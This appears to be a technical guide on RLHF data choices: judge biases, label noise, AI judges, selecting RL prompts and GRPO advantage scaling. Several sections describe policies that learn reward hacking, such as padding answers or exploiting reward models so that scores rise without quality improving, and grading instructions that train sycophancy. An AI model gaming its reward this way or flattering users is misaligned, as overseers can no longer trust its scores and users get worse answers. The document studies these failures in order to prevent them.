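On WebGPT, balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation between reward and length. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned from those annotators was apparently to score longer answers higher. Data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and raising accuracy slightly to 62.5%.

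*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of answers and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. The tone also distorted their marking of specific errors. Asking for separate error labels therefore does not fully correct for tone, because annotators may overlook a mistake that is stated confidently. The study also found that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors and inconsistency. It offers only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

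### Safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes

The largest effect that may come from the choice of judges appears in Ivison and colleagues' comparison of 14 preference datasets. Two of these consisted of votes from Chatbot Arena, whose users judge answers to their own prompts without detailed instructions. The table shows this effect on the safety score of Tülu 2 13B.

| Training | Safety | Instruction following |
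|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| PPO on the same 2023 votes | 79.4 | 49.7 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

No other dataset lowered the safety score below 89.5. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, but this is a conjecture, since they did not have other people judge the same pairs. Another possible explanation is the prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot for something offensive, perhaps to test its limits, will naturally vote for the model that complies, though they might dislike toxic text anywhere else. The improvement in instruction following fits this explanation, because such votes reward doing what the user asked.

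Training on the same 2023 votes reduced safety about half as much with PPO as with DPO. Even so, a team using votes from the public should first check them for harmful requests, or send those prompts to judges who have explicit instructions.

### Random errors

Judges also make mistakes that follow no pattern. They misread an answer, get tired or click the wrong button. If a careful judge would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, A wins with probability

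$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, this gives $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. The reward model then learns a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$ between the scores instead of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$.

| True preference for A | Apparent preference | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
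| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random labeling errors don't change the order of the answers, but they shrink the largest reward gaps the most. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the learned gap between two answers can't exceed $\ln 4\approx1.39$, even if every careful judge would prefer the same one. An answer with a dangerous mistake then loses little more reward than one that is merely worse. A smaller $\beta$ can compensate if all the gaps shrink by the same factor, but it can't restore the proportions between them.

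An error rate of 20% is plausible. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and each labeller missed it independently with probability $\varepsilon$, two labellers would agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$, which gives $\varepsilon\approx0.16$. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which gives $\varepsilon\approx0.25$ by the same formula. These estimates probably overstate carelessness, since people also disagree when two answers are nearly equal or when they want different things.

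Random error averages out as a team collects more labels. With an error rate of 20%, a team needs about $1/(1-2\times0.2)^2\approx2.8$ times as many labels to order a close pair with the same confidence as it would without errors. But if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, extra labels only reinforce it in the reward model. Some biases can look like random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit data for biases that come from the rater's own state rather than from a match between the answer and the user's beliefs. If tiredness made a rater favour short answers late in the day, for example, the error would look random in a small sample but would still push the reward towards short answers.

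### AI judges

An AI judge can apply long instructions to every pair without getting tired. The choice of AI judge seems to matter little, at least among capable models. Lambert and colleagues compared five AI judges for Tülu 3, and the models trained on the judges' labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. A team could reasonably choose among such judges by price. But the scores could be this close even if the judges were wrong, because models trained on similar data may well share the same biases.

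The judge's instructions can still change the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. Those for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using instructions that emphasised each value in one run and its opposite in another.

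For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the instructions emphasised the value. The rate averaged 39.9% with that emphasis and 36.9% in the comparison condition, while a judge with neutral instructions led to 37.9%. Supportiveness made the largest difference, 6 points. The team had chosen values that were likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant instruction can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

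Comparisons between AI and human judges usually differ in more than the judge. Ivison and colleagues trained on two versions of AlpacaFarm, one with human preferences and one with GPT-4 preferences. The average score was 56.2 with the human version and 56.9 with the GPT-4 version, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs, and neither score was much better than the SFT model's 56.8. AI-labelled datasets ranked highest overall, but two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF and the much smaller HelpSteer, scored higher than three of the AI-labelled ones, so even a small set of careful human judgements can compete with AI labels.

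The case for human labels is strongest when a team wants to learn something it cannot write down. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. An AI judge applies its existing idea of a good answer, but people can notice a fault that nobody thought to include in the instructions, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the GPT-4o update. The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared also suggest that groups of people differ in ways a single AI judge could not reproduce unless it were told about them.

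Many projects therefore combine human and AI judgements. Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers rated models trained with AI feedback on harmlessness as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. This division makes sense when a team can state its rules on harmful requests and wants people's reactions to ordinary answers.

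AI labels are cheaper than human ones, so they suit most of the data, but the Skywork project found that volume cannot replace quality control. When the budget is limited, human effort is probably best spent on pairs where AI judges disagree or where the team suspects they share a bias, such as preferring a long, confident answer to a short, correct one. The human judges also need time and access to sources, because Sharma and colleagues found that people without them could be persuaded by a well-written falsehood.

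## Choosing RL prompts that the reward model can judge

After training a reward model, a team has to choose the prompts for reinforcement learning. These prompts should exercise the skills that the team wants to improve. Only the reward model scores the policy's answers, and the algorithm uses every score to update the policy. The team should therefore choose prompts for which the reward model gives higher scores to better answers.

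Many prompt sources meet only one of these conditions. Competition problems are an obvious choice for improving a model's mathematics, but a reward model trained on everyday conversations may score solutions by how tidy they look. The same reward model may judge small talk very well, but training on small talk does little to improve mathematics.

### What an unreliable score does

Suppose that the policy solves a problem in half its attempts and that $\beta$ is 0.05. If the reward model scores every correct solution 0.1 above every incorrect one, the optimal policy is correct 88% of the time. If it scores the incorrect solutions 0.1 higher, perhaps because they sound more confident, the optimal policy is correct only 12% of the time. The reward model may also fail to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and score long solutions 0.1 above short ones. If long and short solutions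 are equally likely to be correct, accuracy then stays at 50% while the share of long solutions rises from 50% to 88%. The average reward rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a team that watches only the reward cannot tell which case it is in.

More generally, let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer. If the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective implies that the average quality of answers to prompt $x$ changes by about

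$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y),\,q(x,y)\big).$$

The covariance equals the correlation between reward and quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Training on a prompt therefore improves the answers little if the scores are unrelated to quality, if all the answers get nearly the same score, or if they are all equally good. If the correlation is negative, training makes the answers worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test for reward models, cites work by Razin and colleagues showing that the spread of the scores matters as well as their accuracy.

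Training on prompts whose answers the reward model can't judge well can also worsen the policy's answers to other prompts, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. For example, if it learns to pad its solutions to mathematics problems, it may start to pad other answers too.

### Three prompt sets and four reward models

Ivison and colleagues tested both conditions by combining three sets of 20,000 RL prompts with four reward models. They trained Tülu 2 13B with PPO and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The prompt sets were increasingly close to the test:

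- random prompts from UltraFeedback
- mathematical prompts mined from UltraFeedback, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations
- questions from GSM8K's own training set

The team used Tülu 2 70B to tag each prompt by task, then picked those tagged as mathematics with as few other tags as possible. The team also removed unclear and non-English prompts and checked a small portion by hand.

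There were two reward models at each of two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. Less than 3% of the mixture came from PRM800K, a mathematics dataset.

With GSM8K questions as prompts, both 70B reward models led to large improvements, and the best run raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with both sets of maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture model and the 70B UltraFeedback model also did poorly with the mined prompts, although these were closer to the test than random UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward models do not generalise well to prompts unlike their training data.

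The rise of 16 points overstates what the GSM8K questions contributed, because PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model reached 58% in a separate run that used all 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts. The comparison between reward models is also slightly confounded, because the team set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.0325 for the 70B models and 0.05 for the 13B ones. It used the higher value for the 13B models because a weaker penalty led to much worse results with the 13B reward model.

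The reward models' trouble with mathematical prompts was not simply an inability to recognise correct solutions. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers by the SFT model, which itself scored 46.0% on GSM8K:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 16 answers | GSM8K after PPO on all UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 60.5 | 51.0 |
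| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 67.5 | 51.5 |

Even the 13B UltraFeedback reward model could pick out many correct solutions. But best-of-16 selection leaves the policy unchanged, whereas PPO keeps moving it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may then have to score answers quite unlike the ones it ranked successfully at the start. Being good at picking solutions doesn't guarantee a good score after PPO. The 70B mixture model was the best at picking them, but it led to a much lower score after PPO than the 70B UltraFeedback model.

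### Changing the mix for a general model

Targeted prompts helped with a single skill, so Ivison and colleagues tried them for general training. They mined 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts, added these to UltraFeedback's 60,908, and drew 60,908 at random from the combined pool. The new set was therefore about 60% UltraFeedback prompts, 20% math and 20% coding.

| Reward model | RL prompts | GSM8K | Coding | Overall average |
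|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| | Mixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| | Mixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| | Mixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| | Mixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

The average fell slightly with every reward model, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough, so shifting the mix away from other tasks slightly hurt performance. But training on the whole combined pool, which kept all the UltraFeedback prompts, did not help further, so losing some of those prompts cannot fully explain the results. The reward models' difficulty with the mined prompts may also have contributed.

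The same change did far more damage to a model based on Llama 3 8B, again with a 70B UltraFeedback reward model:

| Category | SFT model | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |
| Truthfulness | 59.2 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Instruction following | 42.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
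| Average | 61.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 |

The mixed prompts left this model worse than before reinforcement learning. Its scores on reasoning and coding, which the added prompts were meant to improve, fell well below the SFT model's. Ivison and colleagues give no explanation. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model on mathematical and coding prompts, or the run may have become unstable. Part of the drop could also come from a change in format, because the scoring program takes the last number in a GSM8K answer as the solution. A team that saw such a result would need to read the answers and repeat the run before concluding that the prompts were at fault.

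Another of their experiments shows the effect of the task more directly. They ran DPO on subsets of UltraFeedback whose prompts came from different sources. Every prompt had its own GPT-4 judgement, so no reward model had to extrapolate.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
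| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

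ShareGPT's prompts, which come from conversations with ChatGPT, helped most with instruction following but lowered the safety score by more than 4 points. Flan V2, a collection of language tasks, helped most with truthfulness. No single source matched the full set's average score, though the full set was much larger. Even training on TruthfulQA's own questions, which the team had removed from the full set, did not improve the TruthfulQA score, perhaps because there were only 811 of them. Prompts that closely match the test are evidently not enough by themselves, even when every prompt has a judgement.

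### Reward models trained on different prompts

*RewardBench 2* supports the idea that a reward model should be trained on prompts similar to those used in RL. For most prompts in its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The paper also reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, which started from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and used the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data.

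Reward models led to similar results when they had learned from prompts like those used in RL and had started from the same model as the policy, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The policies trained with them roughly matched Tülu 3's DPO model, which averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 before preference training. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had learned only from the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in RL. They dropped most when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, for example from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model.

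The benchmark did not reveal these mismatches. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers, and mismatched reward models could do well at both. Ivison and colleagues likewise found that a reward model's skill at picking answers did not guarantee good PPO training. The Skywork and Tülu datasets also differ in their answers and labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompts. Still, it is a good reason to follow *RewardBench 2*'s advice to train a reward model using the recipe of a top-scoring one, rather than download that model.

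A team can also widen the range of answers its reward model can judge by adding preference data. In the same project, the Skywork data was particularly helpful for recognising safe and on-topic answers, and the Tülu data for recognising factual ones. Training on both gave a better average score than training on either alone for every base model tested. If a team needs RL prompts that its reward model scores inaccurately, it can collect preference pairs for some of them and retrain the reward model.

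### Using the reward model's own prompts

The safest source of RL prompts may be the reward model's training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, states that prompts from outside this data often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse. It gives no figures for these failures, and the team trained without a KL penalty, which may have made the failures more likely.

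NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and synthetic data. For RLHF, the team used a subset of the same prompts, leaving out mathematics and competitive programming because it could check those answers in later stages with rules or by running the code. In early experiments, including the mathematical prompts had lowered results on AIME 2025 by 2%.

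| Benchmark | 8B thinking model, before → after RLHF | 14B thinking model, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 → 75.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 → 67.3 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| IFEval | 66.3 → 45.5 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

The models improved at mathematics and programming even though the RLHF prompts covered neither subject. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF made the models less wordy and repetitive, which helps them finish their reasoning within the length limit. Prompts can therefore improve skills they do not directly exercise.

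Scores on IFEval, by contrast, fell sharply. The report attributes the drop to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's prompts, and to the reward model's preferences, which can conflict with strict constraints. A reward model that judges general quality reliably can still be unreliable about a particular requirement, even on the prompts it was trained on.

NVIDIA repaired this in the next stage by changing the reward. It had found that a program that only checks the constraints lowered Arena-Hard results, since a badly written summary gets full marks as long as it is under 300 words. For the models trained only to think before answering, the team therefore combined the program with the reward model:

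$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(z_i) & \text{if the answer meets the constraints,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the advantage that GRPO would compute from the reward model's scores alone. Every compliant answer gets a reward between 1 and 2, which is higher than the reward for any answer that breaks a constraint. The reward model's scores determine the ranking among compliant answers.

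*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar division by type of prompt. Apple used a reward model for text prompts, including multilingual ones, and for general prompts with images. It used rules to check answers to mathematics problems and to science questions with images.

Apple also trained a separate reward model just to select prompts. This model predicts how well the preference labels for a prompt agree with its own estimates of how helpful the answers are, a property Apple calls cohesion. The selection algorithm groups prompts with similar meanings and keeps those with the highest cohesion in each group. Comparing only similar prompts should prevent the selection from covering only subjects that are easy to judge. Apple reports significant gains, especially in human preferences, but for the whole RLHF stage rather than the selection method alone.

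### The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon researchers chose RL prompts for an open reward model that they had not trained themselves. Rufus-Air is a post-training recipe for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. RLHF, which aims for concise, helpful and harmless answers, is the last of the recipe's eight stages because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a program that checks the answer.

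The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scores 93.7 on the original RewardBench. Its results are more uneven in *RewardBench 2*, where it picks the right answer 94.0% of the time on safety and 96.4% when the task is to recognise an on-topic answer, but only 50.0% when the prompt contains precise instructions.

Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets. They removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, then scored the remaining answers with the reward model:

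| Dataset | Original pairs | Valid pairs | Average score, chosen / rejected | Average tokens, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 / 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 / 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 / −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

Raw reward scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so Arena Human Preference's top average score does not show that it suits the reward model best and is not a good reason to choose it. High scores can even be a warning sign, as *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answer improving, was more frequent and severe where reward scores were higher.

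The gap between chosen and rejected answers is more meaningful but still unreliable. HelpSteer3 has the widest average gap, 6.65 points, yet its prompts worked badly in training. One likely reason is that the gap describes answers already in the dataset. The reward model can easily separate those answers if one is plainly poor, but the policy may write several good answers that are harder to tell apart. Length can also widen the gap. In Arena Human Preference, chosen answers are 69% longer than rejected ones.

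The trial runs led Chang and colleagues to rule out several options:

| RL prompts | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF without filtering | Other abilities declined, most visibly coding and instruction following |
| HelpSteer3 | Reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined |
| Instruction-following and agentic prompts | The reward model could not reliably tell whether answers met complex constraints |

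Agentic prompts ask the model to carry out a task with tools, often over many steps. Amazon left these and instruction-following prompts out of RLHF, but it had already trained both skills in earlier stages with other rewards. For instruction following, the reward came from an AI judge applying a rubric, and the score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints, rose from 63.8 to 77.8 in that stage.

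Chang and colleagues describe these failures without tables of results, and say that some of the recipe's conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations. They report no training results for Arena Human Preference. The HH-RLHF filter removes examples with faulty answers, but RLHF uses only the prompts, so it is unclear why faulty answers should matter. Perhaps they tend to accompany broken prompts. A table comparing training with and without the filter would have helped to settle this.

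The final run used the 75,815 valid HH-RLHF prompts with GRPO and a penalty for excessive length. On Arena-Hard v2, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are surprisingly large, because the prompts come from a 2022 dataset of short, simple conversations and the reward model started from a different model family than the policy. *RewardBench 2* found that mismatch to be the most harmful in its tests. A plausible explanation is that HH-RLHF consists mainly of prompts for helpful and harmless conversation, which the Skywork model is good at scoring, and that what the policy learns from it carries over to harder requests.

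Most scores for other abilities changed little. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.8, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Two of three search benchmarks hardly changed, while the third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. The report gives no before-and-after results for this stage on coding or scientific reasoning, two of the abilities that had declined in the rejected runs.

The length penalty may have affected some prompts more than others. It lowers an overlong answer's reward only when the answer's raw score is positive, and the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. The penalty could therefore lower the reward of one padded answer but not that of an equally padded answer to another prompt, merely because the reward model generally scores answers to the first prompt higher.

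NVIDIA successfully used HelpSteer3 prompts as part of its RLHF prompt set, but HelpSteer3 failed in Amazon's trials. NVIDIA's reward model was nine times larger than Amazon's and had been trained on HelpSteer3, and NVIDIA also removed the mathematical and competitive-programming prompts. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. Good results with a prompt source are therefore weak evidence that it will work with a very different reward model.

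### Deciding whether to use a prompt source

These experiments suggest a procedure that a team can apply to each new source before adding it to the RL prompts:

1. **Sort the prompts by what a good answer requires.** If a program can check the answers, use the program as the reward. If a prompt has both strict constraints and room for quality, combine a check with the reward model, as NVIDIA did. Only the remaining prompts need to rely on the reward model alone.

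2. **Clean the source.** Remove empty, broken and duplicate prompts, and any that appear in the tests. Read a sample, because an automatic filter designed for preference pairs may look at the answers and miss faults in the prompts.

3. **Compare it with the reward model's training data.** Prompts of the same kind are the natural starting point. For an open reward model, look at its benchmark scores by category, since a high average can hide a weakness such as the Skywork model's 50% on precise instructions.

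4. **Test the reward model on the policy's own answers.** Sample two answers to each of a few hundred prompts and have careful judges compare them without seeing the scores. Then count how often the reward model agrees with them, separately for each kind of prompt. With 300 pairs and 70% agreement, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Compare the result with how often the judges agree with each other, which was 73% for InstructGPT's labellers, because even a good reward model will not reach 100%.

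5. **Reject or repair weak areas.** If agreement is close to 50% for some kind of prompt, leave that kind out or collect preference pairs for it and retrain the reward model. Do not accept it because the scores are high or the dataset's own answers are easy to separate.

6. **Run a short trial with and without the new source.** Measure the skill that the prompts should improve and several that they should not affect, including coding, reasoning and instruction following. Reject the source if the reward rises but the target skill does not, or if other skills decline by more than the team is willing to accept.

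7. **Repeat the agreement test on answers from the trial.** If the reward model agreed with the judges before training but no longer does, the policy has moved beyond what the reward model can score. The team can then stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty, or collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers.

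## How many RL prompts to use and how hard they should be

A team can easily collect millions of RL prompts, but in published experiments the benefit of adding more fades quickly. A prompt helps only if the policy's answers to it differ in quality and the reward reflects the difference. When a program checks the answers, the policy's success rate shows which prompts are worth using. A reward model doesn't produce a success rate, and two studies that selected prompts by reward score reached opposite conclusions about low-scoring prompts.

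### Adding five million prompts

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a ByteDance paper, tested the effect of using more prompts. The team started with one million prompts on mathematics, coding, instruction following, creative writing and other tasks, then collected five million more, mostly from open sources. A model of about 25 billion parameters trained with PPO on all six million scored 37.7 on the team's own test set, the same as a model trained on the original million. The performance of the model trained on six million prompts peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

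The scores on the new prompts suggest why adding them did not help. For most tasks the reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning problems the reference was a known solution. For other tasks it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, chosen by an ordinary reward model. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the team read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the reference and had earned their scores through reward hacking. Much of the new data had apparently trained the policy to exploit the reward model.

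ByteDance's remedy, Pre-PPO, selects the prompts on which the policy scores badly:

1. Train the smaller model on all six million prompts.
2. Score its answers to the new prompts with the generative reward model.
3. Normalise the scores within each domain, because some kinds of task score higher than others.
4. Keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, and discard the rest.
5. Add these to the original million and train a new model.

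The team used only the smaller model to select the prompts, then reused them for a model of about 150 billion parameters. The table shows the larger model's results on a harder version of the test set.

| Training prompts | Overall | Science and mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original million | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
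| With Pre-PPO, coding and mathematics first | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 | 36.4 | 37.1 |

Pre-PPO added 1.1 points overall, a modest gain for a preliminary PPO run and five million prompts. In the third row, training began with coding prompts alone, then added mathematics and finally everything else. Human evaluators also preferred this combined version, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 for the baseline, but their ratings don't show how much of the gain came from the selection of prompts and how much from their order.

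On the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that the baseline levelled off, while the model with the selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000. The delay fits the idea that low-scoring prompts are harder to exploit, since reward hacking takes time to develop. When ByteDance kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance fell noticeably. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce. A random tenth of the new prompts would have been a useful control, although those prompts probably wouldn't have helped much, since all five million together added nothing.

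### How many prompts a run can use

How long a model benefits from further prompts depends on the reward. In ByteDance's experiments, performance on tasks checked by a program improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model compared answers with a known solution, performance improved until about step 2,800. Where the only reference was an SFT answer, it improved until about step 2,100 and then got worse.

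Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a similar limit with far fewer prompts. They trained GLM4-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on more than 200,000 prompts with learned reward models. The reward rose steadily, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely moved. They recommend a moderate number of high-quality prompts for training the policy and as many varied prompts as possible for training the reward model. In their tests on 11,000 mathematics questions, adding new questions improved a reward model more than adding the same number of solutions to old ones. This agrees with Tülu 3's finding that distinct preference prompts help more than repeated ones.

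Many runs are also too short to get through a large pool. To see six million prompts once in 4,000 steps, a model would need 1,500 new ones at every step. In the coding stage of the Rufus-Air recipe, whose figures are more typical, Chang and colleagues had 29,405 problems and took the checkpoint from step 33. Each step used 128 problems at first and 64 later, so the model had seen at most about 3,600 of them. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench still rose from 68.6% to 75.9%. The stage for search tasks ran for 40 steps of 32 questions, 1,280 in all. Before collecting more prompts, a team should therefore multiply its planned steps by the number of prompts per step. If the result is smaller than the pool it already has, improving the selection will do more than adding prompts.

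### More answers to each prompt

A team can also use its compute to sample more answers to the prompts it already has. Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, four of which test mathematics, science or programming.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
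| None (SFT model) | – | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Sampling four times as many answers added between 0.1 and 1.1 points. Four answers scored by the larger reward model gave better results than 16 scored by the smaller one. With 16 answers, performance fell significantly on the general, non-reasoning questions from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark. More samples also made the reward rise faster, which does not help if the reward model poorly reflects what the test measures.

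These comparisons don't show how to divide a fixed computing budget between more prompts and more answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues increased the batch size in proportion to the number of answers so that every run had the same number of updates. A run with 16 answers per prompt therefore generated four times as much text as a run with four. Their advice to sample four or eight answers is reasonable for learned rewards, but they didn't test whether four answers to each of four prompts would beat 16 answers to one prompt.

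### Prompts on which every answer gets the same reward

When a program gives each answer a pass or a fail, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which all the answers pass or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. (PPO compares each answer with a predicted reward and also learns little once the prediction is accurate.) If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$ and GRPO samples $G$ independent answers, the chance of this happening is

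$$s(p)=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At a success rate of 50%, the chance that eight answers are all right or all wrong is $2\times0.5^8$, or 0.8%. At a success rate of 95%, it is about 66%, so about two-thirds of the groups contribute nothing.

| Success rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

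Larger groups of answers take more compute, but they can make very hard or very easy prompts useful for training. This may be why Chang and colleagues initially sampled 64 answers per coding problem, far more than Hou and colleagues recommend. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all 64 answers receive the same reward in only 4% of groups.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that a prompt's difficulty changes how often GRPO learns from it, but not the size of the signal when it does. If four of eight answers pass, the advantages are +1 for each passing answer and −1 for each failing one. If seven pass, each passing answer gets +0.38 and the failing one gets −2.65. The squared advantages add up to 8 in both cases because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the total would be 2 with four passes and 0.875 with seven, so prompts of medium difficulty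 would count for more.

### What changes with continuous scores

Exact ties are rare with a reward model, so the calculation above doesn't apply, and filtering out groups with equal rewards removes almost nothing. The risk is instead that GRPO magnifies trivial differences in scores.

Chang and colleagues measured this effect in Rufus-Air's search stage, where an AI judge scored answers from 0 to 1 and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. Suppose one of 16 answers beats the other 15, which all have the same score. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner the same advantage whether it leads by 1.0 or 0.1, and that advantage is almost four times that of a winning answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the advantage would be 0.94 for a lead of 1.0 and 0.09 for a lead of 0.1. The team trained two models that differed only in this step. The model without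 the division scored higher at every matched evaluation on held-out questions, rising from 55.8% to 64.8%, while the other rose from 49.7% to 58.7%.
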